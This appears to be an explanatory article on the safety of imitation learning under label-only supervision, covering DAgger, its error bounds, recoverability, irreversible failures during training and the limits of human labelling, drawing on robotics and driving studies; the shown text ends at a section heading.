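# Safety of imitation learning when the human only watches and labels

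## Who acts and who labels when a machine learns by imitation

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by copying someone who already has it. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to write rules for, such as steering a car, flying a small drone between trees, or folding a box with two robot arms. The demonstrator is the person (or sometimes another program) being copied, and the learner is the program being trained.

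In the simplest version of imitation learning, a demonstrator does the task while the machine records it, and training happens afterwards on the recording. Other methods let the half-trained learner perform the task while a human supervisor watches and continually labels each state with the action the learner should have taken. In label-only supervision, the purest form of this, the labels are used only as training data and do not control the machine. If the supervisor sees a drone turning towards a tree and pushes the joystick the other way, the drone will still carry on towards the tree. There are good reasons to collect data this way, but it leaves an unfinished program in control of the machine throughout.

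### States, policies and rollouts

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) tested the best-known algorithm of this kind on the racing game Super Tux Kart, in which a kart drives at fixed speed along a track that floats in space. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the picture on the screen. The action is a steering value between −1 and 1, which the program picks five times a second. A policy is any rule that turns a state into an action, and a rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish. In this game, a rollout is one lap, or about 1,000 states.

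A policy also indirectly determines which states it will meet. Steering a little too far changes the next picture, which changes the next action, and so on around the track. The symbol d_π denotes the distribution of states that a policy π visits, averaged over all T steps of a rollout. For a good driver, nearly all of d_π lies in the middle of the road, while for a bad driver it includes many states near the edge.

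### Behavioural cloning and DAgger

Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning on demonstrations. The demonstrator, whose policy is π*, drives some laps, and a standard algorithm fits a policy π to the recorded states and actions. Let ℓ(s, π) measure how far the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in state s (for example, 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they agree). Behavioural cloning seeks the policy that minimises the average of ℓ over states drawn from d_π*, the demonstrator's distribution. But when the learner drives alone, it meets states drawn from its own distribution, d_π, so the average over d_π is the one that matters. A small error can take the learner to states the demonstrator never visited, for which it has no examples to copy.

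In the kart game, more demonstration laps brought no improvement. Ross and colleagues attributed this to the laps being too alike, since none of them included a recovery from a mistake.

The obvious remedy is to train on d_π, the distribution of states that the learner's policy π visits. This requires executing π, because nobody can compute d_π when the system's dynamics are complex and unknown, and there is no other way to sample it. This creates a safety problem, since the learner has to make mistakes before anyone can collect good data about them.

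DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) is the procedure that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell built on this idea. It runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy π̂₁. The hat marks a learned policy.
2. In round i, form the policy that will act: πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. This is a mixture of demonstrator and learner, with a weight βᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. Run πᵢ for one or more rollouts of T steps.
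4. For every state s in those rollouts, store the pair (s, π*(s)), the state together with the action the demonstrator would choose there.
5. Add the new pairs to D and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next learner, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D, and go back to step 2.
7. After N rounds, return whichever learned policy does best on validation data.

Step 4 stores the demonstrator's choice regardless of who was acting at the time. The mathematics also uses the same symbol, π*, for performing the task and for commenting on someone else's performance. A planning program does the same thing in both cases, but a person may not.

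With one lap per round, DAgger produced a kart that almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

### The mixing weight

At each step, the machine executes the human's action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018, *HG-DAgger*). If β stays at 1 in every round, the human always drives and DAgger reduces to behavioural cloning. Ross and colleagues typically set β to 1 in the first round only, so that they don't have to specify a starting policy. After that, β can shrink gradually or drop immediately to zero, since their theory requires only that its average over the rounds tends to zero.

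Dropping β straight to zero often worked best in their tests. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., halving β each round did slightly better, with an average distance of 3,030 compared with 2,980 on stages roughly 4,300 long. Their explanation was that early learners kept getting stuck at the same obstacle and filled the dataset with near-identical states. An occasional action from the demonstrator freed them. So they introduced β to get more useful data, and safety became a concern later.

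When β is zero, the acting policy πᵢ is the learner, π̂ᵢ, so the human takes no action in step 3. The human still labels every state in step 4, but in the words of Kelly and colleagues, the human's choice "is never actually executed". This is label-only supervision, and "the simplest form of DAgger" uses it in every round after the first.

A β above zero makes training somewhat safer because the unreliable learner acts less often. The protection is crude, though, because the toss is independent of the state, so the human is no more likely to get control at the edge of the track than in the middle. With β at one half and five decisions a second, the learner would steer alone for at least a full second about sixteen times in a 1,000-step lap. In their driving experiments, Kelly and colleagues started DAgger at β = 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each of five rounds, so by the last round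 the human controlled only about 44% of steps.

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) also used label-only supervision on real hardware. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, they trained a 420-gram quadrotor to dodge trees using one cheap camera. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed while the current learner set its sideways velocity. The pilot's joystick commands were recorded in the dataset but did not steer the drone. One published camera frame shows the learner heading for a tree while the pilot's command to go right of it has no effect on that flight.

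In principle, DAgger needs labels from every situation the learner gets into, which here included crashes. The team instead let the pilot seize control or force an emergency landing, and accepted data from only the "safe" part of what the learner would have visited. They say the theoretical guarantee still holds, provided that some learnable policy can stay inside the safe part. In the indoor tests, among plastic trees, the pilot no longer needed to step in after three rounds. This is encouraging, but the pilot in these tests could override the learner as well as label its data.

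### Who holds control

The override is one of several ways to divide control between a learner and a human. The table sets out the main ones.

| Arrangement | Whose action the machine executes | What settles who acts | Where the human's choice goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Always the human's | Nothing to settle | To the machine and into the data |
| Label-only supervision | Always the learner's | Nothing to settle | Into the data only |
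| Random mixing | Either, step by step | A coin toss with weight β | Always into the data; to the machine on a share β of steps |
| Takeover | The learner's until the human seizes control, then the human's | The human's judgement | To the machine and into the data while the human has control |
| Handover | The learner's until a measure of risk or doubt crosses a threshold, then the human's | The measure and its threshold | To the machine and into the data after the handover |
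| Blocking | The learner's, except where a veto applies | The human, and later a classifier trained on the human's vetoes | A safe action replaces the vetoed one; the veto becomes training data |

Papers on robots often use a coarser division. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, call it human-centric sampling when the human steers and robot-centric sampling when the robot runs its own policy and the human labels the result. They also point out that human and robot actions can't be mixed by coin flip if the human labels a slowed-down video after the run, as the drone team's pilot sometimes did, because there is no live human action to select.

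*HG-DAgger* is a takeover method. Kelly and colleagues also describe an earlier handover algorithm, EnsembleDAgger, which trains several networks and uses the disagreement among their outputs to measure uncertainty. The learner may act only while that uncertainty stays below a threshold. Blocking comes from work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human checks each action the learner proposes before it reaches the environment and replaces any that would be catastrophic with a safe one.

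### Where learners train on their own rollouts today

In robotics, the learning policy often acts while people watch and correct it. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), sorts robot data by who was in control, into demonstrations, autonomous collection, and interventions in which a human corrects a running policy. In one project it covers, sixteen two-armed robots streamed their own attempts, along with human corrections, into a shared store. With about 60 robot-hours per method, the resulting policy averaged 0.95 over eight real tasks, against 0.76 for supervised fine-tuning. The acting policy can also be unreliable. In AutoRT, a system that proposes tasks for robots in unfamiliar rooms, the learned policy succeeded in under 5% of its attempts, and an automatic filter rejected only 17 of 31 unsafe proposals, so people had to keep watching.

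Most of this recent robot work belongs in the takeover row of the table, even when it is still called DAgger. For *Pixel-UMI* (2026), an operator corrected the robot's errors during the run, and the team collected two rounds of 60 successful corrected rollouts for each task. In *ALOE* (2026), a human monitors each rollout and steps in by remote control when the robot is about to drop or damage the phone it is handling. These interventions are frequent in the early rounds and become rarer as the policy improves. Physical rollouts have drawbacks even when nothing breaks, and *HIL-UMI* (2026) lists the need for hardware and operator time and the difficulty of running many sites in parallel.

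Strict label-only training suits language models better, with a second model as the supervisor. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the technique to the same problem that DAgger addresses. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next word at each point the student reached, including points after a mistake. In the standard form, the teacher does not change the student's text. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this stage took 1,800 GPU-hours and gave a better score on a mathematics test than reinforcement learning, which took 17,920.

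Label-only supervision is easy when a language model is only writing practice answers, because a wrong word harms nobody. It is harder when the model is an agent that uses tools. Song and Zheng note that the agent's actions then change the environment in which it makes later decisions, which makes its situation more like the drone's.

### Safety in training, safety after training, and catastrophe

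García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define their subject as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" means that a method can qualify by being safe in only one of the two. The kart that never fell after fifteen rounds is a success as a finished policy. Earlier versions did fall, but this didn't matter because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track each time. DAgger's last step also emphasizes the finished policy. It returns the best policy found, and no step of the algorithm records the damage done by the other policies.

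Training methods can differ greatly in how many unsafe actions they involve. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a reinforcement learner trained directly in the task environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, which counted as unsafe, before it reached the top score. Agents trained inside a learned simulator had no unsafe steps during training because they never acted in the real environment. In experiments from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a standard learner committed violations less often as it improved, so its late policy looked fairly safe, but the early violations had already happened. A filter that checked each action by simulating ahead kept total violations at zero across two tasks and five repetitions.

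In DAgger, choosing β involves a tradeoff between safety during training and the safety of the finished policy. A high β that falls slowly protects the training runs, but too high a β leaves the finished policy with the weaknesses of behavioural cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a satisfactory setting always exists.

How much safety during training matters depends on whether the damage can be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including fairly small events such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the human overseer would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly for a while, which is merely sub-optimal, but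 it must never hit a pedestrian. From here on, "catastrophe" combines both definitions and means an irreparable outcome that is unacceptable even once, including during training.

Such outcomes need to be scored differently from ordinary errors. Plaut and colleagues score a learner by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, including the steps taken while it is still learning. If that chance is 99.9% at every step, the learner has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand steps, which is one lap of the kart game.

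Experimenters usually cannot let real catastrophes happen, so they use substitutes. Saunders and colleagues labeled certain events in Atari games catastrophic, such as the paddle moving too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, though they admit that this is not a bad outcome in the ordinary game. Counting such events measures how often a method lets a forbidden thing happen, but not what changes when the machine cannot be reset after a failure.

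## How the learner reaches states nobody demonstrated, and why some failures cannot be undone

Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that the main danger of label-only supervision is that the learner can reach unseen states and fail catastrophically there. Labels can help if a safe way back exists and the learner has never seen it, but they come too late if there is no way back.

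### How small errors compound

In the Super Mario Bros. experiment, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of Mario standing against one. The cloned policy often got stuck in that position. Ross and colleagues found that more demonstrations helped no more than they had in the kart game.

A learner can also make mistakes by relying on its own past actions. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns from recordings to stop at yellow lights. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the previous action predicts the current one very well, and the learner comes to rely on it. The learner looks accurate on recorded data, but on the road, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes an input to the next decision, and the car keeps braking.

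In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting mismatch for SimLingo, a driving model that steers from camera images. Near-collisions were rare in its training recordings but common when it drove by itself in a simulator. Collisions accounted for 53 of the 68 failures the team analysed.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, so that a rollout of T steps costs at most T, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a rollout under policy π. If a cloned learner disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the demonstrator's states, then

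J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the demonstrator, so ε still describes its behaviour. Over T steps, the chance of making a first mistake is at most Tε. After that, the learner may be in unseen states, where ε no longer applies, and in the worst case every remaining step has a cost of 1. At most T steps remain, so the extra cost is at most T × Tε.

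With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is the highest cost a rollout can have. Reaching it takes an unlucky arrangement of errors, such as a learner that always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right in the demonstrator's states. Its error rate on the recordings is 1%, yet every rollout leaves the demonstrated path immediately. If the errors are spread evenly instead, and every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1, the expected cost is about 37. That is far more than the single error one might expect from a 1% error rate over 100 steps. Errors do less damage in many real tasks, and newer theory identifies cases in which cloning is enough.

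### The bound for DAgger

DAgger does better because it measures the learner's errors in the states the learner visits. How much better depends on recoverability, u, which is the largest extra future cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Formally, u is an upper bound on Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) for every action and every state the learner can reach, where Q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the demonstrator finish the rollout, and π*(s) is the demonstrator's action in state s. A small u means that mistakes are easy to repair.

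Ross and colleagues proved that if a learner disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of its own states, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof compares a series of imaginary rollouts. Let J₀ be the expected cost when the demonstrator takes every step, J₁ the cost when the learner takes the first step and the demonstrator the rest, and so on up to J_T, when the learner takes them all. The gap between learner and demonstrator is then

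J_T − J₀ = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_T − J_{T−1}),

because everything in between cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. The two rollouts in any one bracket differ only in who acts at a single step, k. In both, the learner has acted up to that step and the demonstrator finishes the rollout. If the learner and the demonstrator would choose the same action at step k, the bracket is zero. If they would choose differently, it is at most u. Each bracket is therefore at most u times the chance of disagreement at that step, and over the whole rollout those chances add up to Tε.

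After enough rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected in all the rounds. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, and ignoring the constant, the bound is 1 if u = 1 and 10 if u = 10. If one mistake can spoil the whole rollout, u = T and the bound is 100, the same as for cloning.

This comparison slightly favors DAgger. Cloning's ε measures errors on states the demonstrator visits, whereas DAgger's ε also covers states that learners reach through their own mistakes, where an error rate of 1% may be much harder to achieve.

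### What recoverability measures

Spencer and colleagues illustrate the role of u with three toy problems. In each, one good state has cost 0 and every other state has cost 1. In the easiest problem, a single correct action leads back to the good state. Cloning can still incur a cost of order T²ε there, because the demonstrator never leaves the good state and so never shows how to return. DAgger gets a label for the returning action, which reduces its cost to order Tε. If returning takes k steps, DAgger's cost is of order kTε. If no action leads back, any algorithm, including DAgger, can incur a cost of order T²ε. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) similarly shows that, with a limited number of samples, DAgger improves on cloning when mistakes are recoverable but is no better in the worst case.

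The kart game shows how much u depends on the environment. Because the game puts a fallen kart back on the track, a steering error does little harm. If a fall ended the race, the same error on the first bend could lose nearly all of the lap's 1,000 steps. DAgger would then no longer have its theoretical advantage, even with the same track, learner and labels.

The value of u also depends on the choice of cost. Ross and colleagues point out that u is at most 1 if the cost only counts disagreements with the demonstrator. This holds even beside a cliff, because the definition of u has the demonstrator act after the mistake, and the demonstrator never disagrees with itself. A kart lying at the bottom of the cliff therefore adds nothing further to the count. The Tε bound then guarantees few disagreements, but not few falls. For the bound to cover falls, the cost must include them, which raises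 u.

The definition of u assumes that the demonstrator takes over after the wrong action, but under label-only supervision the learner stays in control. A half-trained policy may be unable to correct a skid that a skilled driver could, so a low u does not mean that an early learner will recover from its own mistakes. The theorem allows for this only by counting the later mistakes as well. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the demonstrator's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the learner cannot copy the demonstrator perfectly. The paper also notes that on cliff-like problems no policy can recover after a single mistake.

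### The point of no return

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a drop at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so if braking is the only way to save it, the point of no return is 2 metres from the edge. A supervisor who gives the label "brake" at 1.5 metres has chosen the best available action, but the cart will still go over.

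When the human only labels, a label given at 5 metres would not have saved this cart either, because it could only help the learner after retraining. But it would be much better training data than the late label, which pairs braking with a state where it is too late for braking to work. The learner might generalise from the late label and brake a little sooner next time, but that label doesn't show how much sooner it needs to brake.

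Zhong and colleagues measured how often labels come too late. In a driving simulator, they let SimLingo drive until it hit something. For each moment in the last two seconds before the collision, they simulated what would have followed from a demonstrator program's plan. The plan was still predicted to end in a collision in 29.6% of cases, and in 43.2% of those from the last second. The demonstrator completes about 92% of the routes in a standard test when it drives from the start. Once it had taken control after a collision, only 0.47% of its plans were predicted to lead to another one.

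The demonstrating program itself caused some of those failures, because it followed a fixed route and responded to danger mainly by braking, even when the car could no longer stop in time but could have swerved. The team therefore added options to shift sideways by up to 3 metres and, at junctions, to slow down without stopping. They defined the estimated point of no return as the last state in which at least one of these options avoids the collision. This point depends on who is driving and what they can do, so it comes earlier for a driver who only brakes.

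Zhong and colleagues had the demonstrator take over when braking alone would no longer prevent a crash. More than a third of the data from these takeovers came from cases in which the search found no safe plan, even with the wider set of options. They caution that their estimate is not a physical limit, because the simulation assumes that other vehicles do not react and the search can miss an escape that exists.

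The room for error also shrinks as the learner nears the point of no return. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) gives the example of a wall. Close to the wall, a small deviation from the demonstrator's action can cause a crash, while far from it a large one does no harm. DAgger's loss counts a wrong steering angle the same way in both places.

Labels from before a crash are valuable when they show how to avoid it. In the driving tests, the full method completed 73.5% of routes, compared with 68.0% when Zhong and colleagues trained only on data from after the takeovers. But to get the earlier labels, they had to let the model crash. They ran the early takeovers separately, because taking over early would have prevented some of the failures they wanted to record. Collisions supplied 47.7% of about 51,000 training samples, and each collision contributed at most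 80, so the model must have crashed at least 300 times in the simulator.

*Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment* (2018) rejects ordinary DAgger for robots that move among pedestrians, because an imperfect policy could put people in danger. It instead records data from a fixed period before a human steps in. *Asking for Help* (2023) similarly objects that DAgger "relies on failing first and then learning to recover", whereas a mobile robot that handles objects should learn to stop before it fails.

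### Why DAgger's guarantee does not cover training

Even where u is small, the theorem leaves four gaps between a good final policy and a safe training process.

The guarantee covers only the best policy that DAgger produces. The policies from the other rounds also control the machine during training, but the theorem sets no separate limit on how badly any one of them performs.

The guarantee also averages over rounds. Its proof relies on a "no-regret" learning algorithm, which brings average regret to zero as the number of rounds grows. Average regret is the learner's average loss over the rounds minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the first policy is wrong at every step and all later policies match the best one, the average regret is at most 0.01 after 100 rounds and at most 0.001 after 1,000, even though the damage from the first round has not changed.

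The theorem can require a very large number of rounds. With unlimited rollouts in each round, the number is roughly proportional to uT. With only a few rollouts per round, the general version requires on the order of u²T² rounds, multiplied by a factor that depends on how certain the guarantee should be. For T = 100 and u = 1, u²T² is 10,000. The kart needed only fifteen rounds, so far fewer can be enough in practice, but fifteen are too few for the theorem to explain that success. Gao and colleagues also note that DAgger's bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data. The required number grows with u, so the theorem requires the most rounds in tasks where each mistake does the most harm.

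The third gap is that no step can have a cost above 1, so a fatal crash on the last step of a rollout counts the same as one clumsy turn. No finite cost properly describes a catastrophe, and assigning a high one loosens the bound. If a crash has a cost of 10,000, u also rises to about 10,000. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound then becomes 10,000, which would allow a crash in every rollout.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the environment resets after each rollout, whatever happened in it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, found this assumption in all the earlier formal work on imitation learning. It suits a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, they write, but not one "with only one car to burn". Another of their examples is a program that imitates a sales representative by emailing potential clients. A ruined relationship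 with a client cannot be reset, and no simulation is likely to anticipate the clients' varied needs. Their own learner has guarantees in environments that never reset, but it sometimes lets the demonstrator decide what to do.

### A cart near a drop

Training can be dangerous even when it succeeds. In this example, a cart learns to drive near a drop under label-only supervision. Training runs for 20 iterations of 10 rollouts each, for a total of 200 rollouts of up to 100 steps. In the first iteration, the cart has a 0.001 chance of falling at each step. Training goes very well, and this risk halves in every later iteration. A fall ends the rollout, and the engineers put a new cart at the start.

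| Iteration | Fall risk per step | Expected falls in the iteration | Chance of at least one fall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.00006 | 0.06 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 86% |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000002 | 86% |

By the last iteration, the cart would fall about once in five million rollouts, and the average over all of training is just under 1% of rollouts. But the expected number of falls during training is about 1.9, and the chance of at least one is about 86%, so engineers with only one cart would probably lose it before training ended.

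Most of the danger comes at the beginning, so faster learning helps little. Even if the cart became perfect after one iteration, the chance of a fall during training would still be 63%. If the risk still halved with each iteration, bringing the total chance down to 1% would require a first policy with a fall risk of about 5 in a million per step, 200 times lower than in the example, and something other than DAgger would have to provide that initial safety.

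The steady halving is optimistic. When Kelly and colleagues tested policies from successive DAgger rounds in simulated driving, performance became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner gained more control. The example also treats every step as equally risky and independent of the others, but real risks tend to cluster in particular places, such as a bend beside the edge. The exact percentages therefore matter less than how early the falls occur.

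### Which studies count failures during training

Most of the DAgger experiments described so far report test performance, and few count failures during data collection. The collision and road-departure rates in *HG-DAgger*, for instance, come from separate test drives in which Kelly and colleagues ran each intermediate policy on the same eight obstacle layouts. In their experiments with a real car, a safety driver watched throughout and the obstacles were simulated, so hitting one would have done no damage. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) similarly plots damage per lap for the policy from each iteration.

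Test results can sometimes replace a training record. In the kart experiment, β was zero after the first round, so the policy tested after one round was also the one that drove the next training lap. Adding up the average falls per lap for every policy would give the expected number of falls during training. Ross and colleagues did not report this total because they were studying how quickly the falls stopped.

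Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, separated safety during training from the quality of the learned policy and included label-only supervision among the methods they compared. One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that earns reward for the distance it covers. They called a method safe if the learner and demonstrator together earned as much reward during training as the demonstrator did alone. Label-only supervision and ordinary DAgger both failed this test. This is evidence that a partly trained learner performs worse than the demonstrator while it is in control, but a low reward may mean that the robot ran slowly rather than fell.

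The same team's *EnsembleDAgger* experiments come closer to counting catastrophes. The task was to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that has to stay upright on a pivot. From some positions, the demonstrator could not bring the rod back upright, and the team recorded a failure whenever a training rollout reached one of them. They repeated a six-round experiment 30 times. One rule for deciding when the learner may act had no failures in those 180 rollouts, while another had failures at both settings they tried. Zero failures in 180 rollouts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7% per rollout, which is higher than the average in the cart example.

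*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) counts every critical failure over the whole of training in a driving simulator, while a human watches and can take over. The paper's own method had about 30, roughly a hundredth as many as the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with. *HG-DAgger* also had far fewer than those methods. Thirty critical failures would be a lot for a real car, and these happened even with a human there to prevent them. In both of these studies the demonstrator could take control, so the counts do not show how often a learner fails when the human can only label.

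## What people can and cannot do when they only watch and label

DAgger's theory assumes that the demonstrator can name the right action in any state. A planning program can do this without seeing the result, but people rely on feedback. A driver turns the wheel a little, sees the car respond and adjusts, so no single movement has to be exactly right. When a supervisor only labels, the car does not respond to the labels, so the supervisor has to predict what each action would have done.

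### Steering a drone that does not respond

Ross and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their drone to dodge trees. The pilot could easily decide between left and right, but struggled to judge how far to turn without seeing the drone react, and often turned too much. The learner copies the size of a turn as well as its direction, so imitating these exaggerated commands could quickly make its flying worse. The team improved the labels by drawing a vertical line on the pilot's screen that slid left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the command would have taken the drone.

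Timing was also a problem, because a pilot who is labelling has to react to the learner's turns instead of knowing them in advance. The computer sent the drone about ten commands a second. If the pilot reacted 0.3 seconds late to a sudden swerve, the dataset would pair about three camera pictures with a command meant for the situation before the swerve. The delay matters more at higher speeds. The team therefore let the pilot label some flights afterwards, on a replay slowed to a third of the original speed, so ten minutes of flying took half an hour to label.

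Labelling is even harder for robot arms, because the label has to specify more than a sideways velocity. *RoboCopilot* (2025) gives the difficulty of labelling past movements as a reason to let the human take over instead. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) uses later versions of the policy, which have learned from human corrections, to relabel the robot's old rollouts instead of asking people to do it.

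### Ten people teach a robot to separate objects

Laskey and colleagues compared labelling with direct control in a pilot study of ten Berkeley students, who knew robotics but not the two training methods. The robot, an arm that could rotate at its base and extend, had to push one of four objects until its centre was at least 10 cm from the centres of the others. The policy was a deep neural network that took images of the table from an overhead camera as input.

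Each participant watched a trained robot do the task, practised both methods, and then steered the robot through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Two policies each learned from these demonstrations plus 40 more runs. For one policy, the participant steered all 40. For the other, the robot acted by itself in two rounds of 20 rollouts, and the participant labelled them afterwards with a mouse, on a half-speed video with an overlay showing the size of each command. The team tested each policy on 30 new arrangements of the objects. Policies trained only on steered runs succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained partly on labelled rollouts.

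Poor labels are only one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the robot's own rollouts took it to places where it had to back up or change direction sharply, which are harder movements to learn than a steady push. On held-out runs from each participant's own data, the policies trained partly on labels had an average error of 3.4 mm in extending the arm, compared with 2.1 mm for the others. Harder movements and inconsistent labels would both raise that error, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

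Laskey and colleagues therefore tested the labels directly. Five participants each steered five more demonstrations and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension, where 1 is perfect agreement. Squaring these correlations shows that the two sets shared 36% of their variation for rotation and only about 5% for extension.

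This was probably an easier test than real training, since people were labelling their own runs and not a robot's mistakes. But they steered with a game controller and labelled with a mouse, and the study has no baseline for how closely two steered runs by the same person agree, so some of the mismatch may have nothing to do with missing feedback. The study also covered only one task and few people, and everyone labelled after the run at half speed. Live labelling leaves less time to think, so live labels could be worse.

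In simulation, where a program supplied the labels, training on the learner's own states did not have this disadvantage. Laskey and colleagues generated 100 random grid worlds in which a robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. DAgger beat demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear model, and the two methods tied when it was a large decision tree. They still tied when the program gave a random label 30% of the time, although both needed more data. Random errors average out with more data, but if a pilot always turns too far, more labels from that pilot will not remove the error.

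### Correct labels can still lead to the worse policy

Laskey and colleagues also constructed a case in which DAgger fails even though every label is correct. A robot moves down a branching tree, choosing left or right three times. The learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right", and it picks the one whose action is more common in its data.

The supervisor chooses left at the top. After that, the best choice is always left on the left-hand side of the tree and always right on the right-hand side. When the robot chooses left at the top, it slips to the right-hand side a quarter of the time. "Always left" disagrees with the supervisor twice after each slip and never otherwise, an average of 0.5 disagreements per run. "Always right" disagrees once in every run, at the top, so it is the worse policy.

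A learner that sees only demonstrations will get this right given enough of them, because left has a clear majority. Three quarters of the demonstrations consist of three lefts, and the rest, after a slip, consist of one left and two rights.

DAgger starts from a small number of demonstrations, m, and slips may dominate them by chance. If they do, the first learner always chooses right. Every rollout then goes down the right-hand side, where the supervisor correctly supplies the labels left, right, right. Each rollout adds two examples of right and only one of left, so the learner never changes its policy. The chance of this is one in four with a single initial demonstration and about 0.04% with ten. Laskey and colleagues prove that it is at least c·e^(−m) for some constant c, so more demonstrations reduce it but never to zero.

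This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best policy on the states the learner collected. On the right-hand side of the tree, "always right" is the better of the two policies. Laskey and colleagues compare this to a racing car that takes a muddy track at a fork instead of the paved road. The car's actions can almost always match the supervisor's after that, and it can still lose the race.

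A learner that could choose differently on each side of the tree would avoid this failure, and modern neural networks are far more flexible than the learner in this example. The example shows only that the failure is possible. The failure also depends on the supervisor having no control. If the supervisor could act at the top of the tree, most runs would go down the left-hand side, and the learner would accumulate examples of going left.

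### What random mixing does to the person at the controls

Random mixing carries out some of the human's actions, but Kelly and colleagues argue that the resulting feedback can be misleading. The car follows the driver's steering at some steps and the learner's at others, which feels to the driver like a lag between the wheel and the car. People notice even small delays like this and tend to push harder. When the car then follows the driver's exaggerated command, the driver has to correct in the other direction. Pilots can make an aircraft swing back and forth in this way, which engineers call pilot-induced oscillation. The combined system can become unstable even if the human and the learner would each be stable alone.

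Under DAgger, these overcorrections also become training labels. Kelly and colleagues suggest that this is why performance became unstable in the later DAgger rounds of their simulated driving experiment. The timing is consistent with this, since the average wait before the car carried out a human command rose from about 0.2 steps to 1.3 as the human's share of the steps fell from 85% to 44%. But they present the explanation as a hypothesis, and the experiment did not measure label quality separately. The later learners also had more control over which states the car visited, which could have disturbed training even with perfect labels.

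*Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the idea. In its experiments, a person steered a robot arm while a second policy deliberately disturbed the commands. In early trials, the disturbances changed direction too often for people to react effectively. The team solved this by holding each disturbance for half a second, or five control steps, whereas a coin toss at every step gives the driver no such time to react.

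Sharing control can also improve the data, if the machine does it predictably. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), Smith, Sun and colleagues combined the human's command with the robot's whenever the human stepped in. The human's command got more weight when the human pushed harder or disagreed with the robot, or when the robot was in an unfamiliar state. With two experienced demonstrators, who both co-wrote the paper, the final policy put a can away in a cupboard in 70% of tests, compared with 40% when the human had taken over completely during training. For scooping almonds, the figures were 50% and 15%.

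Two further results from a simulated coffee-making task bear on Kelly's hypothesis but point in opposite directions. Policies did worse when they learned from the human's raw commands, which DAgger with random mixing also stores, than when they learned from the blended commands the robot carried out. Success was 5% with raw commands and 15% with blended ones after the second round, and 23% and 27% after the third. A fixed half-and-half blend made the robot slow to follow the human, with a typical delay of 1.15 seconds compared with 0.15 under full takeover, but it still produced the better policy, so delay alone does not always ruin the data.

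### Bad labels and lack of authority

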